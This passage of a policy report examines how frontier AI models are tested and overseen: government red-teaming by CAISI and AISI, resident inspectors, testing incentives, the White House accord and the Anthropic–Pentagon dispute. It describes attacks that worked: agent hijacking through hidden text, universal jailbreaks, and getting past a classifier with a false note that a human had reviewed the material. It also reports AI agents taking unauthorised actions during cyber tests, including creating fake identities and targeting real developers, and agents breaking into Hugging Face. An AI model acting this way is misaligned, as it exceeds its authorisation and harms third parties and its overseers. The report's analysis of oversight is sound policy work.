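The agreements don't let CAISI compel access or stop a release, so a developer can withhold a model from CAISI if it expects an embarrassing result, or release the model despite one. CAISI's future is also uncertain, because no statute establishes the centre. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to establish it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but developers could still refuse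 to let it test their models unless Congress also required them to cooperate.

### What government testers have found

In July 2025 CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. The team had studied the system through early access and attacked it after release. It found two new vulnerabilities, which at first seemed useless because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. The team then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, in which hidden text gives the agent new instructions, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have used it to take over the computer systems that the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's own testing before release had evidently missed the flaws. The company fixed them within one business day, according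 to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

AISI's work with OpenAI on biological misuse lasted longer and began before release. From May 2025, its testers attacked the safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 while OpenAI was still building them. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of harmful request. After each round, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the testers tried again.

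AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its policies and trained some of its classifiers further. One set of flaws had let harmful inputs or outputs through without alerting the moderation system. By the end, AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but they needed sophisticated methods and triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

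Both government bodies also tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect attempts to misuse Claude. One attack got past the classifier by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material, a flaw Anthropic then patched. Another disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to address that whole class of attacks, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

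These results depended on generous access. OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) unreleased prototypes and internal policy documents, let its testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic let testers see its classifiers' scores as they worked, so they could tell whether an attack was getting closer to success. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that it needed this kind of access and that both collaborations were voluntary. A developer that gave less access could still satisfy the same agreement, and it would learn less about its model but have fewer flaws to explain.

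The two companies wrote most of the public account of this work and chose which examples to include. Neither mentions a flaw it decided not to fix, or a release it delayed because of a government finding. The examples are good evidence that outside testers catch flaws that a company's own staff miss, and that companies will fix them, sometimes with considerable effort. They are much weaker evidence of how a company would respond to a finding that threatened an important launch.

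A 2026 case also shows that a test can end before evaluators know whether a fix worked. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request AISI tried from OpenAI's list. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

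Across two years of testing, the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined. They are becoming harder to find, at least for some models and some kinds of request. For biological misuse, the expert time needed to find one rose forty-fold between two models released six months apart. Government testing may have contributed to this, but companies were also running their own tests. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of work across three campaigns to test its biological safeguards.

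Government evaluators can also create risks. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions during its cyber tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the agents created fake identities and targeted real software developers. The actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, and AISI identified no harm outside the tests. They were an important finding about how the models behave, but they also showed that AISI had not fully contained the agents. A government that tests models with their safeguards off needs secure facilities as well as skilled staff.

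### Compelled reports, periodic access and resident inspectors

The United States has tried a less direct form of oversight, in which companies had to report to the government on their tests. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, security measures and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. For most models, the requirement applied if training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

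Under this order, the government could require reports from a company that had signed no agreement. But officials would have seen only the company's own results, not the model, and a company could have tested carelessly and still reported its results truthfully. The duty was also easy to remove. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not completed the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked him to use the same act again in its letter of May 2026.

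Periodic access, which CAISI and AISI have, lets officials test the model for themselves, but the developer largely controls when they come and what they see. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry group of frontier developers, defends this flexibility for outside assessments in general, recommending that developers choose the timing and depth most likely to produce useful results. That is sensible if the developer wants to learn as much as possible, but it gives a reluctant developer an easy way to limit what the assessors find.

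The closest form of oversight would put government staff inside the company. Some bills in Congress would do this, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for independent evaluators inside frontier laboratories, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Nuclear power is the best-known American model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept resident inspectors at power plants since 1978 and now has at least two at each plant. They visit control rooms, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees about safety concerns. If they find a serious problem, they alert the plant's operators and NRC managers, and the agency decides whether to take enforcement action.

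The NRC adopted this system because it had not learned enough from visits. Its inspectors had worked from regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants. Even there, they often read records when they could have watched the work, according to GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation*, an audit from the early 1980s.

The rushed update to Model M, which the developer tested with three attempts instead of twelve, shows how much these differences could matter. Under a reporting duty, the developer might have told officials only that it had tested the update and found nothing alarming. With periodic access, CAISI could have run all twelve attempts, but only if the developer had thought the update important enough to submit. A resident inspector would probably have known that the release was behind schedule and could have asked the test team why it had stopped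 after three attempts.

Two resident inspectors at each of the five developers that have agreements with CAISI would be only ten people, compared with about 150 at the NRC. But the nuclear inspectors check compliance with binding safety requirements, and a plant needs an NRC licence to operate. An inspector at an AI company would have no general federal testing standard to enforce. The job would also be harder to do from one place, because a developer may train a model in one data centre, test it in another and change it every few days, so an inspector based at headquarters would learn little without access to the test logs.

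### Whether inspectors grow too close to the company

An inspector who spends years beside the same engineers may come to trust them too much, or start to see a delay from the company's point of view. To prevent this, the NRC discourages resident inspectors from attending social events with plant employees, requires them to disclose existing relationships and moves them on after at most seven years. In its guidance, the NRC tells supervisors to look for warning signs such as accepting a company's information without checking it. It also treats hostility towards the company as a loss of objectivity.

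There is little evidence that resident inspectors lose their objectivity. GAO reported that the NRC had not found this to be a significant problem, although the NRC had only limited ways to test for it. Canada had kept two inspectors at each of its nuclear plants for about 20 years without requiring them to move, and its regulator had not identified any possible cases of lost objectivity. However, both regulators were judging their own staff, and an inspector who has become too sympathetic may report fewer problems. In one case that the NRC did catch, an inspector received a 30-day suspension for accepting free entertainment tickets from a utility employee. He worked from a regional office, so the lack of a permanent posting at a plant had not prevented the lapse.

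Moving inspectors regularly means they have to keep learning new plants, which residents told GAO took one to two years. Some said that small faults they had noticed early on later formed patterns that led them to deeper problems. GAO therefore recommended that the NRC encourage moves without requiring them, and make more use of other checks, such as changing an inspector's supervisor every three years or sending the inspector to another plant for two weeks. The conflict between moving inspectors and keeping experienced ones at a plant remained years later, when NRC staff reported that residents were less experienced than in the past and that departures had risen in each of the previous four years (NRC 1997).

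Close contact between companies and government testers produces some of the best results in AI testing. Anthropic had daily contact with the government testers at critical points, and OpenAI met AISI about once a week. Both companies said that long collaborations uncovered more than single evaluations did. Strict separation from the companies would protect the testers' independence, but the testers would probably find fewer flaws.

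Many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, gave up his Anthropic shares to become CAISI's director in 2026 and was out of the job within four days. Tom's Hardware reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Excluding everyone with such a background would leave far fewer qualified evaluators.

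Inspection can also weaken because the government loses interest in it, and resident inspectors can't prevent their own agency from deciding to inspect less. In April 2026 the NRC decided to phase out its own programme of simulated terrorist attacks on nuclear plants. Congress had required the programme after the attacks of September 11, 2001. *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposed the decision, linked it to growing interference by the Trump administration.

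### Research centres as assessors

In October 2026 Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* that federally funded research and development centres should assess models under Executive Order 14409. Neither the developers nor the officials who make the final decision would then do the technical work. The centres are private organisations, usually run by universities or non-profits, that do long-term research for a government sponsor. Liu named four, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

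Liu objected that the National Security Agency helps set the order's secret threshold and that its director also decides which models have crossed it. With no outside check, a mistake could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

Under the plan, the agencies named in the order would still write the classified benchmarks. When a developer volunteered a model, the Defense Department would assign the test to a research centre, and the developer would give the centre access directly. The centre would run the test in an isolated environment and keep complete logs. It would then send its sponsor a classified report with the methods, the results and their limitations. For each benchmark, the centre would judge whether the model exceeded the threshold or find the evidence inconclusive. The director of the National Security Agency would still make the final decision.

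The third verdict is useful because evaluators under pressure to choose between pass and fail may hide how unsure they are. The plan also answers Gottheimer's objection to outside testers, since these centres already do classified work. Their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for income.

However, they depend on the government. The Defense Department sponsors all four centres and has its own interest in obtaining powerful AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* had earlier proposed a similar centre under the Commerce Department. Putting the evaluators there would give them some distance from the military, but not from the administration. Liu's plan would also classify the reports, so the public would not know if the director had overruled the evaluators.

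Liu suggested budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year, mostly for facilities, hiring and computing power, and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. Even $20 million is twice what CAISI receives now. Because Liu kept the order's voluntary design, the centres could test only the models that developers chose to submit.

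## Profit, and whether companies can be relied on to test themselves

Liu's plan and CAISI's agreements are both voluntary, so much still depends on how hard a company is willing to look for faults in its own product. Critics of the AI industry doubt that anyone should rely on companies to do this, whatever their leaders say about safety. A company pays for testing and loses time to it, while much of the benefit goes to people who never buy its products.

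### Why a sincere company might still test too little

The time lost to testing may matter more to companies than the money. An early draft of Executive Order 14409 gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release. Technology companies pushed for 14 days, and the final order allows 30, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks each called President Trump to oppose the longer period, arguing that it would slow American companies relative to Chinese competitors. OpenAI supported the original draft. Since the review was voluntary in both versions, the effort to shorten it suggests that even a few weeks of delay can seriously hurt a company's business.

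Companies can also weaken a test by rushing it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cited a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had called for faster model testing and that the testing then lacked proper security checks. Staff had raised security concerns months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

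Critics also argue that the harm can fall on others, as it did in that case, where the victim was another company. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, said that a race was driving developers to make unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people", according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Economists call such a cost an externality. Pascal wants to address it through legal liability, regulation and an end to the race.

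After the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that his actions showed "exactly why he cannot be trusted", the Associated Press reported. She called Nvidia an example of why technology billionaires can't police themselves. But the hearing was about the risk that advanced chips could reach China, so it is weak evidence about how AI developers test their models.

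Pascal's version doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with human lives. When WIRED asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered "No, not yet", according to *Follow the Power*. Amuse on X, the newsletter that published the piece and is hostile to Coxon, objected that he had offered a forecast and no evidence of wrongdoing. That is true, but he expected competition to put pressure on a laboratory that was still behaving well, and that forecast deserves an answer.

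Anthropic presents itself as a careful developer, but its finances could put it under commercial pressure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, says the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) put Anthropic's agreements for computing capacity at $475 billion over the next decade, most of which it can't cancel. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimated its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. To meet commitments of either size, Anthropic needs its next models to come out on time and sell well.

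Competition may also determine which companies remain at the frontier. A developer that often delays releasing models to test them earns less and finds it harder to pay for the next one. Over several years, the leading developers could be the ones that delayed least, even if none of their executives decided to care less about safety.

### An illustrative calculation

An honest manager could decide against a worthwhile test. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a thorough test of Model M costs $50 million. Untested, the model has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of harm, perhaps by helping criminals shut down hospitals and banks. The expected harm is 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million. Testing would halve that risk, so it is worth $100 million to society, twice what it costs.

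The developer would bear only a fifth of the harm, through compensation and repairs. Hospitals, patients, banks and their customers would bear the rest. The test is therefore worth $20 million to the developer, which saves $30 million by skipping it. Society loses $50 million as a result.

The same reasoning works for other figures. Let *p* be the chance of harm, *H* the size of the harm, *r* the share of the risk that testing removes, *s* the share of the harm that the company bears, and *C* the cost of the test. The test is worth its cost to society when

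*p × r × H > C*

but it is worth its cost to the company only when

*s × p × r × H > C*

With the figures above, society gains from the test if the chance of harm is greater than 0.5%, but the company gains only if it is greater than 2.5%. If the chance is between the two, a company that follows its financial interest will skip a test that would benefit society.

In practice nobody knows the chance of harm, and the company makes the first estimate. If its staff honestly believe the chance is 0.3%, they will think the test is a waste of money for everyone. Colleagues under pressure to release the model will be glad to agree. Running the test is the best way to find out whether they are wrong.

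### Liability, reputation and a race

A law that made the developer pay for all the harm would raise the test's value to the developer from $20 million to $100 million, and the developer would run it. Even liability for half of the harm would make the test worth its cost. This is why Pascal and other critics put liability at the centre of their proposals.

However, a company can't pay more than it has. If Model M's developer owned only $5 billion, it could expect to save at most $25 million by testing, so it would skip the test even if it were fully liable. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, so it could pay for a $20 billion accident, but not for the worst disasters it describes. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's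 IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Injured people would also have to win in court, and the law is unsettled. Duball noted that Anthropic has told investors it is unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots. The plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

Concern for its reputation can give a company a financial reason to test when liability doesn't. Suppose an accident would cost Model M's developer $8 billion in lost sales, on top of $4 billion for its fifth of the harm. Halving a 1% risk of losing that $12 billion is worth $60 million, which is more than the test costs.

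But some of the damage to reputation would fall on other developers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any frontier model could harm the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A company therefore bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness, and even a careful one can be hurt by its rivals' mistakes.

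A race can cancel the effect of reputation. Suppose testing delays Model M by a month, and in that month $40 million of profit goes to a rival that skipped its test. The rival has the same costs and benefits. The table shows each company's gain or loss, in millions of dollars, compared with neither testing.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests** | Developer +10, rival +10 | Developer −30, rival +40 |
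| **Developer skips the test** | Developer +40, rival −30 | 0 for both |

If the rival tests, the developer gains $10 million by testing and $40 million by skipping. If the rival skips, the developer loses $30 million by testing and nothing by skipping. Each company therefore does better by skipping, whatever the other does, even though each would be $10 million better off if both tested than if both skipped. Society barely loses from the delay itself, because most of the $40 million only moves from one company to the other.

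Anthropic's position is close to the one predicted in the table. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, the company will give outside evaluators a place in its offices whatever other companies do, but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. A company can hold this position sincerely, and a rule that binds every competitor could serve both the company's interests and the public's.

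### Telling a sincere warning from a sales pitch

Outsiders rarely see the figures that a company uses to decide whether to run a test, so they have to judge its intentions largely from what it says. But companies with very different motives can say the same things. A developer may warn the public about its technology because it fears the technology, because it wants its product to look powerful, or because it hopes for rules that its competitors can't afford.

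Anthropic has a commercial reason to talk about safety. Boston 25 News reported that the company uses its attention to safety to attract business customers. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. Some of that imbalance comes from securities law, which requires companies to tell investors in a prospectus how they could lose money. Anthropic's risk section was 93 pages long, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing. Anthropic therefore disclosed more than a competitor did, but the length of the section isn't evidence of how well the company tests its models.

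People who accuse companies of lobbying usually allege regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. In October 2025 David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In August 2026 he attacked a proposal for an industry body that would test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices where Americans wait in line for driving licences, and predicted that the queue for testing would help China win.

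Sacks also doubts the independence of private evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to give desks and access badges to outside evaluators such as METR. Sacks replied that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion article, agreed with Sacks. It said that airlines gained so much influence over the Civil Aeronautics Board that the board never approved a new major carrier in 40 years. It also argued that audits are a fixed cost, which a large company can absorb easily and a startup cannot.

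Fixed costs do fall harder on small companies. A $50 million test would cost a company with $10 billion in revenue 0.5 per cent of that revenue, but it would cost a company with $100 million half. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as Carson's proposal did through its spending and revenue thresholds. Townhall also named Meta as the competitor with the most to lose, but Meta had made more than $60 billion in profit the year before, so the cost of an audit would be very unlikely to push it out of the market.

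The Townhall article made a better point when it said that Amodei had asked for transparency and outside audits but never mentioned product liability, which would cost a successful developer far more. A company can sincerely believe its warnings and still prefer the remedy that suits it. Noah (2026), writing from the left in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, had a similar worry. He thought Trump was foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but he didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

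*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) disputes the claim that AI companies invented the danger for profit. Alexander cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. He also noted that several company leaders had given the same warnings before they had AI companies to promote.

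This is strong evidence that the concern is real and extends beyond the industry, but it can't show that a rule one company supports is fair to its rivals. The largest companies also didn't all want the same rule in 2026. OpenAI backed the longer government review that Musk and Zuckerberg opposed.

People who distrust the companies favor opposite policies. Warren concludes that Congress must pass binding laws. Sacks has said that the companies, not regulators, bear the main responsibility for making AI safe. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. His position would leave testing to the companies, including one he accuses of exploiting fear for commercial gain.

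Supporters of contract conditions can avoid much of this argument, because an inspector who reads a company's test logs doesn't have to decide whether its executives are sincere.

### The case for leaving testing to developers

Defenders of company-led testing argue that the people who built a model understand it best. They know what data it learned from and which parts of its training went badly, and they can test it during training, long before an outsider sees it. Trump made a similar point after meeting the companies' leaders in September 2026, telling reporters that it was very hard for somebody to come in and "get into these models" because they are so complex.

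Developers do have this advantage over inspectors, but they may still know too little about their own models, and understanding them is getting harder. Anthropic's models now write a large share of its code and do some of its safety research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. Nat Purser, whose organisation wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer, told the Associated Press that oversight is becoming harder as models grow more powerful.

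Testing methods also change faster than rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier report from the House's own AI task force, Duball reported. A company can replace an outdated test within days, while an agency would have to amend a contract and Congress would have to pass a bill. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defended the White House accord partly on the grounds that companies need room to invent better safety methods as well as better models. The same freedom would let a company make its tests easier just as quickly.

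A developer can also lose business if its model fails. A bank won't keep paying for an agent that deletes its records. According to The New Republic, Anthropic's prospectus warns that dangerous abilities may come to light only after release and force the company to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense". A test that finds the fault earlier saves that money. In the illustrative calculation, an expected saving of $30 million from finding faults earlier would be enough for Model M's test to break even for the developer.

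Customers are much better at punishing failures that harm them than failures that harm other people. A bank will notice if an AI agent damages its systems, but it has less reason to ask whether the same model could help a stranger make a weapon. In principle, insurers could fill this gap by charging more to cover poorly tested models. But they have no long record of AI accidents to base prices on, and Anthropic doubts that they could cover the largest losses.

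Some companies have given up business for the sake of safety. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Anthropic also lost federal business by refusing the Pentagon's terms on how the military could use its models. In September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company sometimes chose not to train a model at all. No federal testing law forced these decisions, which show that developers don't always follow a simple calculation of profit and loss.

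### What a past sacrifice says about the next decision

Outsiders can learn more about a company's sincerity from an action that costs it money than from its public statements. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is sincere about safety. A sincere company would issue public warnings 90% of the time, and an insincere one would do so 80% of the time to get attention or helpful rules. Hearing a warning should raise the observer's estimate only to about 53%. Now suppose a sincere company would hold back a profitable model 40% of the time and an insincere one 10%. Seeing a company hold one back should raise the estimate from 50% to 80%.

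These invented figures depend on the act being truly expensive, and outsiders may misjudge the cost. Holding back Mythos Preview meant giving up sales, but it also drew worldwide attention to how capable the model was. The dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence because Anthropic has told investors that the dispute could significantly harm its reputation and lead customers to delay or cancel purchases. But the dispute was about how a customer could use a finished model, so it is much stronger evidence of the company's willingness to lose money for a principle than of how thoroughly it would test a model that was behind schedule.

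*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It accepts that Anthropic made a real sacrifice for one of its positions, but asks who would have the authority to stop the company from building its next model once it had public shareholders. It also asks whether outsiders would notice if a company quietly decided not to train a dangerous model. The public may never learn of such a decision, so even sincere restraint may do little to earn trust.

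Companies could also have to give up more money for safety next time. Anthropic was worth around $4 billion in 2023, when it promised to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. It removed that promise in February 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. By autumn its stock market value was likely to exceed $1 trillion. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow its releases or limit what it earns from its best models.

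Anthropic has some protection against impatient shareholders. According to its prospectus, a trust run by people with no financial stake in the company can generally elect a majority of the board. On most other shareholder matters, a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes. Investors who disliked a delay would therefore struggle to force the company to release a model.

This arrangement leaves the decision with a small group of founders and trustees. If they are careful, the company can be too, at some cost to its profits. But the founders can leave or change their minds, and Mowshowitz noted that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The arrangement also does nothing to reduce pressure from rivals. He took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its competitors unless it automates its own research with AI, which is one of the activities that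 most need testing.

### The White House accord

Company-led testing in the United States took its present form on 29 September 2026, when six technology companies and President Trump signed the one-page White House accord. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

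It commits each company to what it calls four layers of controls and audits. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduced most of the text:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
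- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Johnson described it as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. NDTV Profit (2026) reported that the accord contains no penalties or means of enforcement, and that it doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. The companies were already doing some of what it calls for, or had promised to.

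The accord covers more than the first of the four testing duties. Monitoring during training, for example, could catch a dangerous agent well before release. But the accord sets no standard for a good test. The results go to a committee of the company's own board, and the company doesn't have to tell the government or the public. The accord sets no threshold for the duty to fix problems, and it doesn't require a company to hold back a model while it makes repairs. Model M's developer could satisfy every layer with its three hurried attempts if its auditor and board accepted them.

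Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology, and told reporters that it was only a start. According to the accord's text, it may make sense over time to turn the four steps into laws or regulations.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomed the promise of outside audits but explained that an audit could easily mislead. A developer might hire the firm that helped design its controls and agree on a narrow scope that leaves out the main risks. Customers would learn very little from the favourable report. She wanted minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their commercial ties and independent checks on their work. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from such rules, but the gaps she described are plain from the accord's text.

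The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. In principle this could ease competitive pressure, since each company would be more willing to test if it knew that the others were testing too. But the accord gives the companies no way to check on one another, so each would still have a reason to skip an expensive test and hope that its rivals ran theirs. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warned that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued the companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

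The accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the administration set some at a meeting between its AI task force and the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what the companies had agreed to do.

| Due by | Step for each company |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
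| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping to the accord |

The dates make it easier to check whether a company has acted, for example whether it has an auditor by 1 January. But they are as voluntary as the accord itself, and the White House statement that CNA (2026) quoted describes the last one only as an aim. Stan also noted that no date requires the auditors to finish their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, spend the winter agreeing on what the audit will cover, and release its next model before the auditor has reported to the board.

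## The case against the government as both customer and overseer

The White House accord leaves the companies to decide what an audit covers and how to respond to it. Contract conditions and government testing would give officials much more of that power. Critics object that officials have their own interests, because the government would oversee models it also wants to use.

A customer may want fewer safeguards because it may want to make the requests they block. The agency in the hypothetical contract needed an assistant for its case files, so it lost nothing by accepting a version of Model M that refuses hacking work, but a military cyber unit would lose the ability it was paying for. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in a January 2026 essay that democracies need firm limits on their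 own use of AI.

Officials can also use contracts to punish some companies and favour others. Tillipman points out that the federal government is the largest buyer, writes the rules for buying and controls who may sell, and that no ordinary customer has all three roles. A company that offends the government could lose every agency's business, and perhaps the business of other contractors too, whereas offending an ordinary customer loses it one account. A company may therefore keep quiet about a danger, or accept terms that have nothing to do with safety.

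A third worry is that an agency may overlook the failures of a model it depends on, because replacing the model would disrupt the agency's own work. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a late test of the updated Model M points to $30 million of expected harm if the agency keeps using it. The agency would bear $5 million of this harm, and a replacement would cost it $12 million. Replacing the model would leave society $18 million better off but the agency $7 million worse off. This gives the agency a reason to ignore the result, much like a developer's reason to skip the test.

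The main evidence on all three objections comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that began in late 2025.

### The contract and the two refused uses

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The department had cleared the company for classified work after 18 months of vetting.

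Anthropic gave the military more freedom than it gave ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But its terms always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance of Americans and autonomous warfare. Amodei explained that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to conduct autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake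 could do. Anthropic based both judgements on its training and testing of the model. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term into every AI contract. A separate argument began that month after an Anthropic executive, talking to a defence software vendor, questioned Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The court record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities or the operation itself. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

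Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that the department's many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude its products from some or all defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

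### From a contract dispute to a government-wide ban

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two laws.

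Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. The two parties said it included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. OpenAI was a rival that stood to gain from his company's loss, so his opinion is weak evidence about the agreement's terms. But the speed of the deal shows that when the customer can go elsewhere, a supplier with stricter terms loses the business and may not prevent the use it refused.

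Agencies with no part in the dispute began to comply with Trump's order almost at once. The Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management stopped using Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its classifier for nuclear questions, sent the company stop-work orders. The court did not specify in its account whether the classifier was among the projects affected, but the order made no exception for safety work.

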